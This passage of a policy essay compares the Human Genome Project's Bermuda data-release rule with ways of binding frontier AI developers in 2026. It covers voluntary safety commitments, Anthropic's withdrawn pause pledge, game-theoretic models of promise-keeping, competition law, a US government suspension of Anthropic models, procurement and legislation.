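so it benefits only if its chance of being ahead is below one in six. Ten evenly matched companies would each expect to gain 0.4, and all of them might sign. Three evenly matched companies would each expect to lose 1, and none would sign unless it cared about the public benefit. A small group is easier to gather in one room, but each member is also more likely to end up paying for the rule.

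Frontier AI in 2026 looks more like the group of three. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google know they would lose a great deal if they had to release the weights of their best models, while Moonshot already releases its own. The companies know much less about whose model will first show a particular dangerous ability or cause the next serious incident. A rule about warnings and incident reports therefore has a better chance of attracting all of them.

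Companies are also less sure what their positions will be in several years. In May 2022, *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues) listed Meta among the developers that favoured broadly open release and OpenAI among those that controlled access. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had released an open-weight model and Meta was hinting that it might keep its best models closed. This uncertainty could make it easier for companies to agree now to a rule that takes effect in, say, 2030. But the rule wouldn't cover models released before then, and at the current pace those may matter most.

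### Bermuda's conditions in 2026

Early agreement alone would not have made the Bermuda rule binding. Five other conditions helped, and AI in 2026 meets few of them.

| Condition | Human genome, 1996–98 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | 13 centres compared their output in 1998; two had earlier produced about half the finished sequence | Three leading closed developers and a handful of open-weight ones |
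| Dominant funders | Two paid for about 90 percent of the human sequencing | Many private investors and customers |
| Shared need to coordinate | The centres had to divide one genome between them | Companies train separate models, but all want to avoid accidents |
| Visible output | Anyone could count the sequence a centre had posted | Anyone can see a released model, but not one in private use |
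| Valued membership | A place in the HGP brought work and credit | No group that a developer would badly miss |

AI comes closest to the Bermuda case in its number of producers. According to *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), a fairly small number of for-profit companies, most of them Western, had made most of the release decisions for highly capable models. But the leading open-weight developers are now mostly Chinese. An agreement among the American companies would leave them out, and the American and Chinese governments regard each other's AI industries as rivals.

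The largest difference between the HGP and frontier AI is funding. Maxson Jones and colleagues report that some participants in Bermuda wondered whether funders should end the grants of scientists who were "seriously defaulting" on release. Nobody can do that to a frontier developer. Lilian Coral writes in Stanford Social Innovation Review that Congress spent $3.8 billion on the HGP between 1988 and 2003. Investors valued Anthropic alone at $965 billion in May 2026, so a public grant on the HGP's scale would give a government little leverage over it.

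Membership mattered because each centre needed the others. Michael Morgan of the Wellcome Trust recalled that if a laboratory did not cooperate, the big centres "would just roll over them" and sequence its region themselves. The same threat worked on Germany and, less openly, on Japan. By contrast, a company that leaves an AI agreement keeps its staff, customers and models, and may gain customers from those that stay.

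### The record of voluntary promises

Liang and colleagues at Stanford University wanted a review board to help developers decide which outside researchers could access their models. A researcher would submit a two- or three-page proposal describing the project, the access it required and any risks. At least three reviewers, including the developer, would assess the proposal. The board would then make a recommendation to the developer, who would make the final decision.

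Norms would emerge from a series of such decisions, so nobody would have to agree on a general rule first. Outsiders could see if a developer ignored the board. The board would also benefit developers by bringing them help from outside researchers and sharing responsibility for difficult choices. These incentives do not seem to have been enough, since companies in 2026 still decide for themselves who gets access.

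A meeting at Bellagio, Italy, in April 2024 more closely resembled the Bermuda meeting. Eighteen experts, including some from leading AI companies, signed the statement that Bateman and colleagues published. They agreed that open and closed models both have a place, and that some future models could be risky enough to justify slower or more limited release. They called their points "not commitments for action by the authors or their organizations". The scientists in Bermuda had also voted only as individuals, but six weeks later Francis Collins put their rule into grant conditions. Nobody at Bellagio could make the points agreed there binding in a similar way, and the statement left open who should have the power to enforce release decisions.

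The following month, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to say in it which risks it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below the thresholds the company had set. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and one leading Chinese developer, Zhipu, but not DeepSeek or Moonshot.

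Several companies published frameworks, which varied widely in quality. *Beyond the Binary* describes where they stood in July 2025. Mistral, a French signatory, had published a framework for filtering what users type into its models, but had not added tests of what the models could do. Meta had a fuller framework, but released its most advanced open-weight models without publicly assessing them against it. This did not break the framework, which had not promised such disclosure. It is difficult to show that a company has broken a promise when it writes its own thresholds and checks its own compliance.

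### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic made a more demanding promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous ability. The wording was a little softer than the promise's reputation, as the company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training", quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

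On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment. It now publishes a list of what it plans to do whatever its competitors do, and a longer list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also sets itself public safety goals and grades its own progress, but describes these as "nonbinding". Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change:

- **Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they finished.
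- **Governments had acted slowly.** The company had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade them and other developers to require safeguards too. American politicians had instead come to care more about competitiveness and growth.
- **One company might be unable to meet the higher standards alone.** For example, researchers at RAND, a policy institute, had concluded that protecting weights against the most capable states was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

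An executive also gave competition as a fourth reason, telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

The first reason is a serious problem for any rule with a threshold, and the RAND example supports the third. But neither explains why Anthropic had to drop the pause rather than clarify when it would apply. A pause would protect the public in exactly the situation where a company cannot make a model safe enough by itself. Competition explains the decision better. Anthropic made the promise when the highest levels were several generations of models away, and withdrew it before reaching them, when keeping it had begun to look like a competitive disadvantage.

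*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, and some that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth much. It is fairer to say that the policy never bound the company very tightly, because Anthropic could rewrite it without anyone else's consent. Anthropic's page of past versions lists three more revisions by the end of May.

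The policy still led Anthropic to build filters against questions about chemical and biological weapons, which were running by May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later required developers to publish frameworks of this kind. The Bermuda rule also began as the practice of a few laboratories before anyone with power adopted it.

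### When a promise needs a penalty

A simple model of two companies, A and B, helps separate promises that companies will probably keep from those they will probably break. Each company either keeps or breaks its promise. The numbers are illustrative and show A's gain first, then B's.

| What the companies do | Sharing reports of attacks | Delaying launches for outside review | Delaying launches, with a penalty of 3 |
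|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the promise | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A breaks it, B keeps it | 2, 0 | 5, 0 | 2, 0 |
| A keeps it, B breaks it | 0, 2 | 0, 5 | 0, 2 |
| Both break it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | −2, −2 |

The companies' first promise is to tell each other about attempts to misuse their models. If B shares its reports, A gets 3 by sharing too and only 2 by holding back, because B will soon stop sending A warnings. Each company will keep this promise without outside enforcement as long as it expects the other to keep it. If A expects B to hold back, A will hold back too, so the companies need some initial trust. Promises to share incident reports and to rate weaknesses in a common way are probably of this sort.

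The second promise is not to launch a model until outside reviewers have finished with it. If B waits, A can gain 5 by launching first. If B doesn't wait, A gets 1 by launching and 0 by waiting. A therefore does better by breaking the promise whatever B does, and so does B, although each would do better if both waited than if neither did. The executive's remark to TIME describes the company that waits alone and gets 0.

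A penalty of 3 cuts the gain from launching first from 5 to 2. A company then does better by keeping the promise, even if its rival breaks it. But the penalty applies only if the breach is detected. If only half of all breaches are detected, the expected penalty is 1.5 and launching first is worth 3.5. A company that expects its rival to wait then does better by breaking the promise. To prevent this, the penalty would have to exceed 4.

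Repetition can sometimes replace a penalty. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *w* of another, and that after one breach neither company ever trusts the other again. A company that always keeps the promise expects 3/(1 − *w*). One that breaks it immediately gets 5, followed by 1 in every later round, which comes to 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Keeping the promise is at least as good if

*w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

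Two companies that expect to compete for decades could therefore hold each other to the delay. If they think one may soon gain a permanent lead, *w* is low and they need an outside enforcer. A third company that never signed makes the agreement harder to keep, because it can take customers from both while they wait.

### Agreements between rivals

Companies that agree on when to launch their products may also break competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the EU has a similar ban. The genome centres faced much less of this risk because they weren't selling their sequence data.

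An agreement between competitors can be illegal even if it has a good purpose. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, even though the association argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers nearly €3 billion for fixing prices and coordinating when to introduce cleaner engines.

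If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google privately agreed to hold back new models for three months, they would run a similar risk. A shared format for safety notices would be much less risky, because each company could still decide what to sell, when and at what price. The companies could reduce the risk further by letting an independent body write the standard and by not telling one another their launch dates. Competition law also generally allows them to ask a legislature to impose the delay. The law is therefore a bigger obstacle to a private agreement to slow down than to promises the companies would mostly keep without enforcement.

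### American leverage in June 2026

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could change a frontier developer's release plans within hours. It began with a voluntary arrangement, which President Trump set out on 2 June in an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and design a framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The president specified that nothing in that part of the order authorised a mandatory licence for releasing models.

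Ten days later the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had to switch both models off for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter did not explain its security concern in any detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the method exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. This is the company's account, and officials may have known more than they told it.

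The government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, then relaxed the controls on both models at the end of June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic offered to let federal authorities test new frontier models before release. The executive order had called a similar arrangement voluntary. Anthropic also offered to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating ways to bypass safeguards.

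OpenAI also came under pressure. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June the company confirmed it would at first give its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, and warns that such limits could help Chinese competitors.

Officials reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that the larger companies have read the framework, while most open-source developers have had to guess what it says. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders do not know which models it covers or whether developers may still share models with foreign governments. In November the administration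 declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, The Information).

These events are strong evidence that a state can provide the penalty that voluntary promises lack, but weak evidence that it will enforce a release norm, because parties can share a rule only if it is public. German officials could read the Bermuda text and see what the HGP's leaders wanted from them, whereas a small developer in 2026 cannot tell whether its next model needs government review. The administration also used its power to get early access for itself and limit access for others, with no duty to tell the public what the tests found.

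Executive action is also easy to reverse. President Biden ordered frontier developers to share safety test results with the government, and Trump cancelled that order within hours of taking office (Loesel, 2026, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*).

### Governments as funders and buyers

A public funder could require early disclosure from every AI project it pays for, as the NIH did with sequencing. This would cover universities and perhaps a public model of the kind Coral wants, but few frontier developers depend on research grants. The US government has said it wants to support open models, but even for these, the executive branch has limited resources and influence, according to Just Security.

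Governments have more influence as customers. In July 2025 the Trump administration planned to require that any frontier model the government buys reflect "objective truth" and avoid ideological bias, according to Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). A similar condition could require sellers to publish their safety notices on time. Unlike a grant condition, it would reach companies that pay for their own training.

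A government that enforces a release rule through its purchasing could also use that power for other purposes. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department punished Anthropic by labelling it a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. A purchasing condition would therefore work better if the government published it beforehand and applied it equally to every seller.

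### Computing suppliers and investors

In the early 1990s a British national centre supplied gene mappers with materials and a database, and expected their results in return. Maxson Jones and colleagues report that its managers warned that scientists who did not share would "find themselves waiting for service". Companies that rent out computing power could enforce a release rule for AI developers in the same way, for example by reserving their largest clusters for developers that publish safety notices.

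Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among the largest of these suppliers, but they also build their own models. A developer would reasonably worry about a competitor judging its compliance, and an agreement among the suppliers to refuse a customer could break competition law. A government could instead set the terms through its controls on chips. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) stresses that developers lose control of their weights once they publish them, so such controls have to apply before release. The controls would affect Chinese developers only to the extent that they rely on foreign chips.

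Investors could insist on a release rule before they provide money, but most would lose out if the rule delayed revenue. They have more reason to worry about unexpected government action. Bove suggests that Anthropic wanted better relations with the administration partly because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and buyers might not want a company whose products the government could switch off. A public, predictable rule would reduce that risk.

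Selling shares also gives a company's promises some legal weight, because US law lets investors sue over misleading statements that affect a share's value. A listed developer that falsely says outsiders review every model may have to pay damages. But a company can protect itself by promising less, so its lawyers would probably prefer nonbinding goals like Anthropic's to a commitment to pause like the one Anthropic used to have.

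### Legislatures

A legislature can bind companies that want no grant, contract or membership, which the HGP's funders could not do to Celera. It can set a penalty, pay for inspectors and apply the same deadline to every competitor, so that a company waiting for a review does not lose customers to one that doesn't wait. A statute would also settle most of the competition-law problem. Anthropic objected to the June directive but still said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

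The First Amendment limits what American legislatures can require or ban. Courts have not settled whether model weights count as speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) advises lawmakers to build in free-speech protections regardless. A ban on publishing research about a model would face stronger objections, since a research paper is clearly speech. Companies might also challenge a duty to publish their opinions about risk, but a duty to report test results and incidents would probably be easier to defend.

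A law also applies only within its jurisdiction, although foreign companies often have to follow it to sell there. The EU could require Moonshot to publish evaluations before offering a paid service to European customers. If Moonshot left that market instead, people in Europe could still download its weights from elsewhere. China's government could impose the same duty at home if it chose to. An American law could therefore govern what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish about their tests, but a minimum delay before anyone releases comparable weights would need China's agreement too.
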